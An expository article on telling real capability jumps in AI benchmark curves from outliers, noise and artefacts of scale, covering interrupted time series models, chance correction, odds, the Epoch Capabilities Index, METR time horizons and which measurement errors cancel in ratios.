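# Detecting sudden capability jumps in AI from normalised performance curves

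## What counts as a jump in a performance curve

Researchers track AI progress mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score stands in for a broader ability that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and uses GSM8K as its example. GSM8K's tasks are grade-school word problems, its scoring rule accepts only an exact match with the right answer, and it is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

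A performance curve plots such scores against training steps, model scale or release date. A new point usually falls close to the trend set by earlier ones. Occasionally a system scores far above that trend, and people call this a jump. They use the same word whether the cause is a one-time rise in capability, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, chance, or a fault in the test.

### Training steps, scale and release date

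Training adjusts a model's internal parameters in many small steps, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Testing each checkpoint gives a curve of one model's performance as it learns. These curves can rise abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes "grokking", in which a network's accuracy on its training examples rises early but its accuracy on unseen examples rises only after a delay.

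A curve over scale compares finished models that a developer built in much the same way but at different sizes or with different amounts of computation. The sizes usually differ by multiples, so the axis is logarithmic and neighbouring points can be very far apart in scale. The dispute over emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack and large models seem to have, is about these curves.

When performance is plotted against release date, analysts usually study the frontier series, which consists of the models that each beat every earlier model on a measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this series by default in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and excludes models that only tie the previous best score.

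The three axes differ in how much else changes from one point to the next. Very little else changes between checkpoints in a single training run, and a developer who wants more detail can repeat the run and save more of them. Between two frontier releases, the model's size, data, training method and computation per answer may all have changed, and nobody can add past releases to fill the gaps. A jump on one axis also may not appear on another. If outsiders test only the finished model, a skill that appears suddenly halfway through training leaves no visible step in the frontier series. A large rise between two releases can also come from a skill that grew gradually during training.

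### Steps, bends, plateaus and outliers

Whether a point is surprising depends on the trend before it. Statisticians who study the effect of, say, a new hospital policy on infection rates extend the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happened. *Interrupted time series analyses* (2013) defines a change in level as the difference between the first observation after the event and the value that the old trend predicts for it, and a change in trend as the difference between the slopes after and before. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* puts both into one equation:

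$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score at time $t$, and $T$ is the breakpoint, the time at which the trend may change. $D_t$ is 0 before $T$ and 1 from $T$ onwards. The line before the breakpoint has intercept $\beta_0$ and slope $\beta_1$. The change in level is $\beta_2$, and the change in slope is $\beta_3$. The error term $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation in the score that the lines don't explain.

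A *level shift*, or step, is a one-off rise after which progress continues at its old rate, so $\beta_2$ is positive and $\beta_3$ is zero. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a step at the same moment. A *plateau* is a stretch whose slope is zero within a stated margin. The margin is needed because measured scores almost never repeat exactly. Scores of 50, 51 and 50 form a plateau if movements of a point or two are ignored, but otherwise count as a rise and a fall. An *outlier* is a single score that lies off an otherwise unchanged trend. A *smooth curve* has no breakpoint. Its slope may grow a great deal, as on an exponential curve, but only gradually.

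Error in the scores can produce several of these shapes. Random error varies from one repetition of a test to the next, and it shrinks as testers add questions or repetitions. Part of it comes from the choice of questions. Bean and colleagues point out that the questions in a benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For a model that gets half of 100 independent questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about 1.6 points. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, so readers often have to calculate the standard error themselves.

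Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, so repeating the test does not remove it. For instance, about a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model can get the answer right but fail on the format.

Measurement error can cause a lasting shift in a performance curve as well as an isolated outlier. *Intervention analysis for integer-valued autoregressive models* (2023) notes that statisticians often read an isolated outlier as a measurement error, because it alters one observation without affecting later ones. But suppose testers relax a strict format rule just before one release and keep the new rule from then on, and that this adds ten points to each score. The curve now has a perfect level shift, even though no model has become more capable.

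### Four scores and three continuations

Take a series of equally spaced releases that score 10, 20, 30 and 50. The first three gain 10 points per release, so the old trend predicts 40 for the fourth, and the fourth beats it by 10. Three simple continuations are open:

| Shape | Scores of releases 1–4 | Release 5 | Release 6 | First release to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 60 | 70 | 9th |
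| Slope change | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 70 | 90 | 7th |
| Outlier | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 50 | 60 | 10th |

On the day of the fourth release, the three rows are identical, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, derived a general version of this result. They considered four kinds of disturbance: an isolated outlier, a level shift, a temporary change that fades, and a shock that spreads into later values through the series' own dynamics. If the disturbance falls on the last observation, its estimated size under all four is the gap between the observation and the model's prediction, in this case 10. The temporary change adds another possible future to the table. Chen and Liu suggest shrinking the effect to 0.7 of its size each period, so the excess of 10 would become 7 and then 4.9, and the next scores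 would be 57 and about 65.

Slope changes are not on their list, but the same problem arises. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* explains that an analyst needs at least two measurements on each side of a break to estimate a change in slope, because a line needs two points. The example has three measurements before the break but only one after, so the change in slope can't be estimated.

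A smooth curve could also explain the scores. An exponential that multiplies the score by about 1.71 per release gives 10, 17.1, 29.2 and 50. It misses the second score by three points and the third by less than one, and both differences are well within the random error of a 100-question test. Someone who accepts this curve would see no break and would expect the next score to be about 85.

If the scores had no error, the fifth would be enough to choose among the rows of the table. With a standard error of 5 points it might not be enough, because a fifth score of 55 would fit an outlier and a level shift equally well. The gap between the slope-change and level-shift rows then grows by 10 points with each release, so a real change of speed should become obvious fairly soon. The level-shift and outlier rows stay 10 points apart, so if the scores are noisy, only an average over several releases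 can distinguish them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a project on sudden advances in the history of technology, gives the rule of thumb that after one discontinuity its researchers generally do not assume future progress will be much faster, but after two in a row they do.

Some ambiguity remains even with perfect later data. Suppose the scores do go on to 70 and 90. If the breakpoint is at the fourth release, the equation gives a step of 10 points and a slope that rises from 10 to 20. If the breakpoint is at the third release, the slope changes by the same amount but there is no step. Both versions fit all six scores exactly. They differ only in what they imply happened between the third and fourth releases, when nobody took a measurement.

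The frontier series, which includes only scores that set a new record, can easily make a high outlier look like a breakthrough followed by a stall. In the outlier row, the fifth release scores 50, which only ties the record, so the series omits it. The series therefore shows a jump, no change for two release intervals, and then a new record of 60. Unluckily low scores do not have this effect because they do not set records.

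Outside evidence can help before the later releases arrive. Testers can run the fourth model again on fresh questions, which would expose a lucky score, or try it on other benchmarks. If the developer reports a new training method that its next models will also use, an outlier becomes less likely, though this doesn't show whether the change is a step or a bend. In a separate article on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) found that statistical procedures may be unable to determine the type of a disturbance near the end of a series, and they saw this as a possible reason to combine forecasts with human judgement. According to *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026), several outlier processes can always be found that generate the same contaminated series, so even with more data an analyst has to judge which explanations are plausible.

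The example also depends on ten points representing the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. This may not be true of raw percentages, which is one reason researchers use measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to many benchmarks, and the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

### A jump is relative to the sampling interval

The best score rose from 30 to 50 between the third release and the fourth. Capability inside the laboratory may have climbed evenly over the whole interval, or it may have stayed at 30 until the last week. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod (2009), in *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process*, describe the two extremes. Without some assumption about the process, the same observations fit both a continuous path that runs straight from each point to the next and a path that stays flat between observations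 and moves only by jumps.

Epoch AI prepares its frontier data in both of these ways. One version carries the best score forward day by day, which makes a staircase, and the other draws straight lines between records. The choice matters because on a staircase, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. If the underlying capability grows steadily by 10 points a year and there is one release a year, the best available model is on average six months old, so the staircase runs about 5 points behind. With monthly releases, it runs less than half a point behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the staircase by more than 4 points on average, even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

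A test for true jumps exists, but it needs far denser data than AI releases provide. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod compare changes over a short interval with changes over one twice as long. They raise every change to the fourth power, so that large changes dominate, then divide the total for the long interval by the total for the short one. A real jump is about equally large at either spacing, so the ratio approaches 1, whereas continuous random movement gives a ratio near 2. These limits hold only as the interval shrinks towards zero. They applied the test to every transaction in the Dow Jones stocks during 2005. A frontier series has only a handful of new records a year, which is too few for a test of this kind.

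Assumptions can make up for some of the missing data. *Optimized Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2017) deals with jumps at a known boundary and explains that, without observations right at the boundary, the data do not determine the size of the jump. Assuming a limit on how sharply the curve can bend narrows the size to a range. A limit on speed would help similarly in the AI example. If smooth progress could not have exceeded 15 points between releases, then at least 5 of the 20 points came as a step. The 15-point limit would have to be justified by something other than the curve itself.

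A claim about a jump needs to state an interval, because an observer can check "twenty points within six months" but not "discontinuous" on its own. The same holds within a training run. If accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% over 2,000 steps, a developer who tests every 5,000 steps may see an abrupt jump, while one who tests every 100 steps sees a gradual rise across about twenty measurements.

### Why forecasters and safety policies need the distinction

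Forecasters often extend the frontier trend into the future. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a scale that combines many benchmarks. The last column of the table shows that such a forecast can have the series reaching 100 at the seventh, ninth or tenth release, depending on how one score is read. Ho and colleagues also want to detect accelerations because some researchers expect AI to automate AI research, which could speed up progress. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that promptly detecting a level shift near the end of a series can improve predictions.

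In debates about the future of AI, "discontinuous" has a related meaning. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* reserves the word for a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in either capability or its rate of change. A single smooth curve that becomes extremely steep counts as fast but not discontinuous, though people living through it may notice little difference. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work) considers AI that helps to improve AI. Each advance might come only a little faster than the last, yet the process could speed up so much that it would look much like a discontinuity.

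Continuity also doesn't make progress predictable. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* points out that an S-shaped curve is continuous but notoriously hard to extrapolate from its early part, while a regular staircase is discontinuous but easy to extend after a few steps. On this view, the important question for safety is whether future progress will resemble past progress, because that affects whether people will know when dangerous capabilities are close and can respond in time.

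Developers face the same problem when their safety policies tie safeguards to a level of capability or, in some cases, to the rate of progress. If the safeguards in the example have to be ready when a model scores 100, a level shift brings the deadline forward by one release and a slope change by three. The developer has to start preparing after the fourth release, before it can tell from the scores whether the jump is a level shift or a slope change.

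## How scores are put on a common scale

The four releases in the earlier example scored 10, 20, 30 and 50, and the last gain stood out because it was twice as large as the one before. If those scores are percentages of correct answers, an analyst could just as well express the same results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The last gain is then 3.2 times the one before. On the logarithm of the odds, it is only 1.6 times the one before and barely larger than the first gain.

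Researchers normalise scores, or convert them to a common scale, because raw scores from different tests are hard to compare. A score of 40% is weak on a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, but it may be remarkable on research-level mathematics problems. The choice of normalisation also affects how large a jump looks.

### Guessing, ceilings and human references

The usual correction for guessing subtracts what a random guesser would score and divides by the range that remains:

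$$s = \frac{p_{\text{raw}} - g}{m - g}$$

Here $g$ is the guessing rate and $m$ is the highest attainable score, which is below 100% if some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong. Epoch AI applied this formula to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and set negative results to zero.

The formula follows from assuming that a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its raw score (with no ceiling) is then $s + (1 - s)g$, and solving for $s$ gives the correction. On four-option questions, a raw score of 30% becomes 6.7% and a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, so the corrected score triples while the raw score grows by a third. A ceiling below 100% doesn't change these ratios, because both corrected scores have the same denominator, but it increases the difference between the corrected scores. With a ceiling of 90%, the corrected gain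 is 15.4 points instead of 13.3.

Ratios of corrected scores are unreliable near the guessing rate. On a 100-question test, the standard error of a 30% score is about 4.6 points, nearly as large as the weaker model's 5-point lead over chance. The ratio would have been 7.5 if that model had scored 27%, and 1.5 if it had scored 35%. The assumption of random guessing is also too simple. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and then guesses, will score 50% on average. Under the formula, it counts as knowing a third of the answers and nothing about the others.

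Scores relative to a human use the same arithmetic. The score of some starting solution replaces $g$ and a skilled person's score replaces $m$, so 0 means no improvement on the start and 1 means parity with the person. This only shifts and stretches the scale, so it can't turn a straight trend into a bent one. But the result does depend on which person sets the standard. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix the same issues.

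For tasks with a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues also use human performance as the cut-off for a pass. On the eight-hour research tasks in their suite, an AI agent must reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Any lower score counts as a failure, so this method discards partial progress.

### Odds

Percentages leave little room for improvement near the top. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gains only five points, yet it makes half as many errors. Odds, $p/(1-p)$, reflect this better because they more than double, from 9 to 19. The table compares the rise from 90% to 95% with the rise from 30% to 40%, assuming four-option questions. Each entry is the later value divided by the earlier one.

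| Measure | 30% to 40% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Chance-corrected score | 3.00 | 1.08 |
| Odds | 1.56 | 2.11 |
| Odds after chance correction | 3.50 | 2.15 |

The first rise is the bigger jump on three of these measures, but the second is bigger on plain odds. An analyst who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore defend calling either rise the bigger one.

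Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning, if draws count as half a win. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, whether the players are beginners or masters. Log-odds are also convenient for benchmarks because they turn an S-shaped curve of scores into a straight line.

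### The Epoch Capabilities Index

None of these conversions helps to compare two models that took different tests. The ECI does this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale. In the ECI, each whole benchmark plays the part of an item:

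$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which IRT calls discrimination. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. Rearranging the formula shows how capability relates to odds:

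$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}} = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$$

One extra point of capability therefore multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, $e^{\alpha_b}$, wherever the model starts.

A benchmark's slope strongly affects how sudden progress looks to someone following that benchmark alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

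A benchmark's difficulty also matters. OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice papers for a school mathematics competition, while FrontierMath is a much harder mathematics benchmark. The scores used here come from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (extended thinking) | 140.6 | 69% | 7% |
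| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The three models are almost evenly spaced on the ECI, but their gains on individual benchmarks are uneven. From the first model to the second, scores rise by 62 points on the competition papers and 6 on FrontierMath. From the second to the third, they rise by 18 points on both. Progress therefore looks like a leap followed by a slowdown on the competition papers alone, but like an acceleration on FrontierMath alone.

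Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise smoothly with time or computation. A model qualifies only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. The curve's steepness is $\alpha_b$ times $\text{score} \times (1 - \text{score})$, which is $0.25\alpha_b$ at 50% and $0.0475\alpha_b$ at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an error in the ECI about five times as large at 95%. An apparent jump by a model near the ceiling of the available benchmarks therefore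 deserves extra caution.

The formula does not determine the units. As Ho and colleagues explain, an analyst can add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it, and the predicted scores stay the same. Epoch AI settles the matter with two anchors, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

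The ratio of two ECI values is meaningless because it depends on where the scale puts zero. GPT-5's value is 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the ECI, but on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, which puts zero at the difficulty of an easier benchmark, the two models have values of about 2.65 and 1.81, a ratio of 1.46. The ratio of two gaps is the same on both scales, so one model's gain can meaningfully be called twice another's. The anchors have no uncertainty of their own, so the margin of error on any other model describes its position relative to them.

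### The time horizon

The ECI infers the difficulty of a benchmark from how well AI models do on it. METR uses human working time instead. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, timed the successful attempts and took their geometric mean as the length of the task. (For some tasks they had to rely on estimates.) They then fitted a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures:

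$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human time $t$. The agent's 50% time horizon is $h$, because the formula gives $p = 0.5$ when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's curve with $\log h$ as capability and $\log t$ as difficulty, except that the slope is specific to the agent rather than the benchmark.

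METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI works on its own. A model's success rate also varies across tasks near its horizon, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

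The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. With natural logarithms, it implies that the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so the task length must satisfy $(h/t)^\beta = 4$. Solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For any other success rate $p$, $\frac{1}{p} - 1$ replaces $\frac{1}{4}$. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

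A model can therefore jump on one horizon without changing on the other. If $h$ doubles while $\beta$ falls from 1 to two-thirds, the 80% horizon stays the same. Such a model has started to succeed at some longer tasks without becoming more reliable on shorter ones.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, steady progress of ten points a year appears as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as fourfold annual growth on a chart of the horizon. Progress looks steady on the ECI chart and explosive on the horizon chart mostly because the vertical axes differ.

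### Does any scale measure amounts of capability?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither chart shows how much more capable one model is than another. That would require an interval scale, on which equal differences always represent equal amounts, just as a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. The size of the ECI's intervals comes from the logistic curve that Epoch AI chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two.

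In IRT, such a curve is called a link function, and the available data barely distinguish one from another. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It achieved an $R^2$ of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve, and did about equally well at predicting scores held back from the fit. But the choice of curve affects the measured size of a gain. On a single benchmark, the straight line treats a rise from 50% to 60% as equal to one from 85% to 95%, whereas the logistic curve makes the second rise about three times as large.

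This disagreement affects the ECI less than it might seem to, because a model's ECI depends mostly on the benchmarks where it scores somewhere in the middle, and the two curves nearly coincide there. Lewis thinks that switching to another common curve would change the detail but not the broad picture. He is more troubled by the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, apart from shifting and stretching. One benchmark might have many easy questions and a few very hard ones, while another might have questions of nearly equal difficulty. Statistical methods such as Mokken scaling allow for different shapes, but they recover only the order of the models, because any change to the capability values that keeps the order would fit the data equally well.

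Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Two closely matched models could therefore swap places in the ranking if Epoch AI changed the mix of benchmarks.

The time horizon also depends on the assumed curve, especially for the best models, which are close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR fitted a range of reasonable alternatives to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR then altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the logistic curve shallow,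 with a slope of roughly 0.6. Without those failures the slope rose to nearly 1, and the steeper curve passed through 50% at a shorter task length. So a model with strictly better results can receive a shorter 50% horizon, and the order of two models may depend on the choice of curve.

As an example, Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, to its successor, Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain from a single version update would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of AI research up to Opus 4.5. Lewis considers this absurd. On a logarithmic scale, the update is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 doublings from GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds, to Opus 4.5.

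Measurement error explains some of the gap between the two models, and the gain on the 80% horizon was only about 40%. But even with perfect data, it would seem odd for the latest gain to exceed all earlier progress. This happens whenever a quantity more than doubles, and METR's series has doubled many times. A reader who accepts that each doubling outweighs all previous progress can still treat the horizon as a measure of capability. The example appeals to intuition and doesn't refute that position. It also doesn't cast doubt on the measurement itself, since minutes are real units and the 2.5-fold growth figure is as reliable as the fitted curve behind it.

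Another reason Lewis gives for preferring the logarithm is that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with how hard they find it. Few people would say that a maintainer in METR's comparison who fixes an issue 18 times as fast as a contractor is 18 times as capable, since much of the advantage comes from knowing the code. If differences in human time exaggerate differences in ability, a scale built from human time will also exaggerate differences in AI ability.

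Epoch AI nevertheless describes the ECI as linear. Its *FAQ* says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. The FAQ adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points.

Part of this claim holds by construction. If the logistic curve is right, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, whatever its starting level. The claim also has some indirect support from Ho and colleagues, who found that frontier capability rose roughly in a straight line over time and with the logarithm of training compute, although neither was used in the fit. Such simple relationships make a scale useful for forecasting, but they don't show that its intervals are the true ones, because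 exponential growth in the time horizon is a simple relationship too.

Whether equal gains on the ECI are equally impressive depends on people's judgement, and the only available comparison counts against the index. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet many people found the later one less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the gain less noticeable, or that data on the early models were too sparse. Lewis replies that the intervals on the scale were only ever a product of the modelling assumptions. The ECI now starts in 2023, so it no longer covers the comparison that would test these explanations.

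It seems reasonable to treat the ECI as linear over a short range, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. So comparing the rates of progress in the year before and the year after a release is safer than comparing a gain at a score of 100 with a gain at 150.

### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about jumps hold however this argument is settled. Let $y(t)$ be capability at time $t$ on one scale, and let $f$ convert it to another. The function $f$ need only be strictly increasing, so that a more capable model always gets a higher number, and continuous, so that $f$ itself has no jumps.

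Converting a score $y$ with a continuous, strictly increasing function $f$ can neither create nor remove a true discontinuity. If $y$ jumps at time $T$ from a lower level $L$ to a higher level $R$, then $f(y)$ jumps from $f(L)$ to $f(R)$, which is higher because $f$ is strictly increasing. If $y$ has no jump, neither does $f(y)$, because a continuous function of a continuous function is continuous.

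Rescaling can change the size of the jump, however. The distance from $f(L)$ to $f(R)$ can be any positive number, and so can its ratio to the growth that came before. For the scores of 10, 20, 30 and 50, an analyst could define a new scale on which they become 0, 1, 2 and 3 and join these points with straight lines. The new scale meets both requirements, but the jump at the fourth release disappears. The same can be done for any finite list of rising scores. Without further assumptions about the scale, a series of releases establishes only the order of the models, and an analyst cannot use it to distinguish between a level shift, a slope change and a smooth curve.

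A change of scale can also make steady progress look steep in places. If capability rises by one ECI point a month, scores take almost three years to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, and 13 months on one with ARC-AGI's slope. With a slope of 1, the same rise would take less than three months and look nearly vertical on a chart that covers ten years. Converting the scores to log-odds would restore the straight line. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that designers can produce these steep stretches by filling a benchmark with tasks of similar difficulty.

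Shifting or stretching a scale distorts trends much less than conversions in general can. It multiplies every slope by the same number, so it doesn't change the slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after a breakpoint divided by the rate before it. Moving the ECI's anchors only shifts and stretches its scale, so it could not create or remove an acceleration.

Sharp bends are also more robust than gradual ones. If $f$ is smooth, with a positive derivative at the score where the bend occurs, the chain rule gives

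$$\frac{\text{new slope just after } T}{\text{new slope just before } T} = \frac{f'(y(T)) \, y'(T^+)}{f'(y(T)) \, y'(T^-)} = \frac{y'(T^+)}{y'(T^-)}$$

where $T^-$ and $T^+$ mean just before and just after $T$. The derivative of $f$ cancels, so the bend keeps its date and its slope ratio. This applies only at the breakpoint itself. Slopes averaged over a year on either side cover different parts of the scale, and the conversion may stretch these parts by different amounts. If $f$ has a corner of its own, it can add a bend that was not there before. A corner might appear where a measure passes from one set of tasks to another, and Lewis suspects that something similar contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

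Two common scoring steps fall outside these rules. Setting all scores below the guessing rate to zero can hide a jump below that level, because this step is not strictly increasing. Applying a pass mark can create a jump, because it is not continuous.

Converting scores to another scale does not change the date on which a model reaches a milestone, provided the conversion preserves the order of scores. If a model is the first to match a particular expert's score in March, it does so in March on every such scale. This is a good argument for following milestones directly instead of collapsing them into one number, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends. It also means a jump can be described without units. For example, "no other developer matched this model's score for nine months" holds whether scores are given in percentages, odds, ECI points or minutes.

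## Which errors cancel in a ratio and which do not

The statement that no other developer matched a model's score for nine months needs no units, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the scores. Most benchmark scores are somewhat wrong in absolute terms. If two systems were scored on the same flawed test, comparing them removes part of the error, so researchers often trust the ratio of two scores more than either score.

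A *shared systematic error* distorts the scores of all compared systems in the same way, and a suitable comparison can often remove it. A *differential error* affects some systems more than others, so it remains in the comparison. If it raises the newest model's score relative to the others, it looks like a jump.

### Common factors and offsets

Suppose a grading program rejects one correct answer in ten at random. On average, every model then gets 0.9 times the score it deserves. If $A$ and $B$ are the true scores of two models and $b$ is the common factor, $b$ drops out of their ratio but not out of their difference:

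$$\frac{bA}{bB} = \frac{A}{B}, \qquad bA - bB = b(A - B)$$

A common offset does the reverse. If a lenient rule adds $a$ points to every score, the difference is still right, but the ratio is wrong unless the two models are equal:

$$(a + A) - (a + B) = A - B, \qquad \frac{a + A}{a + B} \neq \frac{A}{B}$$

Many tests have both problems. With guessing and a ceiling, for instance, a true score of $s$ becomes a raw score of $g + (m - g)s$, so the guessing rate $g$ is the offset and the range above it, $m - g$, is the factor. Whenever the measured value $x$ equals $a + by$, where $y$ is the true value, dividing one gain by another removes both:

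$$\frac{x_3 - x_2}{x_2 - x_1} = \frac{b(y_3 - y_2)}{b(y_2 - y_1)} = \frac{y_3 - y_2}{y_2 - y_1}$$

The analyst doesn't even need to know $a$ or $b$. The table applies several distortions to the four scores from the earlier example.

| Distortion | Scores of releases 1–4 | Last score ÷ previous score | Last gain | Last gain ÷ previous gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 1.67 | 20 | 2.0 |
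| Factor of 0.9 | 9, 18, 27, 45 | 1.67 | 18 | 2.0 |
| Offset of 5 | 15, 25, 35, 55 | 1.57 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Guessing at 25%, ceiling of 95% | 32, 39, 46, 60 | 1.30 | 14 | 2.0 |
| Loss of $y^2/200$ points | 9.5, 18, 25.5, 37.5 | 1.47 | 12 | 1.6 |

Common factors and offsets in the scores also do not affect the slope ratio, provided that they stay the same before and after the breakpoint. This condition fails if testers relax a format rule at the breakpoint.

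The last row of the table shows an error that no simple comparison removes. It could arise if wrong official answers were concentrated among the hard questions, where the models that lose points are mostly strong ones. The error follows the same formula for every model, but the formula isn't linear, so the last gain shrinks from twice the previous one to 1.6 times.

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts usually work with their logarithms. An error that multiplies every horizon $h$ by the same factor $b$ adds the constant $\log b$ to every logarithm, because $\log(bh) = \log b + \log h$, and so doesn't affect the growth rate. If the error instead gets steadily larger for longer horizons, so that the measured horizon is $bh^c$, the logarithm is $\log b + c\log h$. Every growth rate is then wrong by the factor $c$, but the slope ratio is still correct because $c$ cancels.

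### Random errors that move together

Random errors don't cancel exactly, but they partly cancel if they tend to push both scores in the same direction. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the relative errors of two scores (each standard error divided by its score), and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. The relative error of the ratio is approximately

$$r_{A/B} = \sqrt{r_A^2 + r_B^2 - 2\rho\, r_A r_B}$$

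The formula follows from taking logarithms. The logarithm of $A/B$ is $\log A - \log B$, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance. A small relative error in a quantity is almost equal to the error in its natural logarithm. The formula is rough for large errors, unless the analyst measures them on the logarithmic scale from the start.

If two scores each have an error of 40% and the errors are independent, their ratio has an error of about 57%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio's error is only about 18%. For any two errors of equal size, the ratio is as uncertain as each score when the correlation is 0.5, and less uncertain when the correlation is higher.

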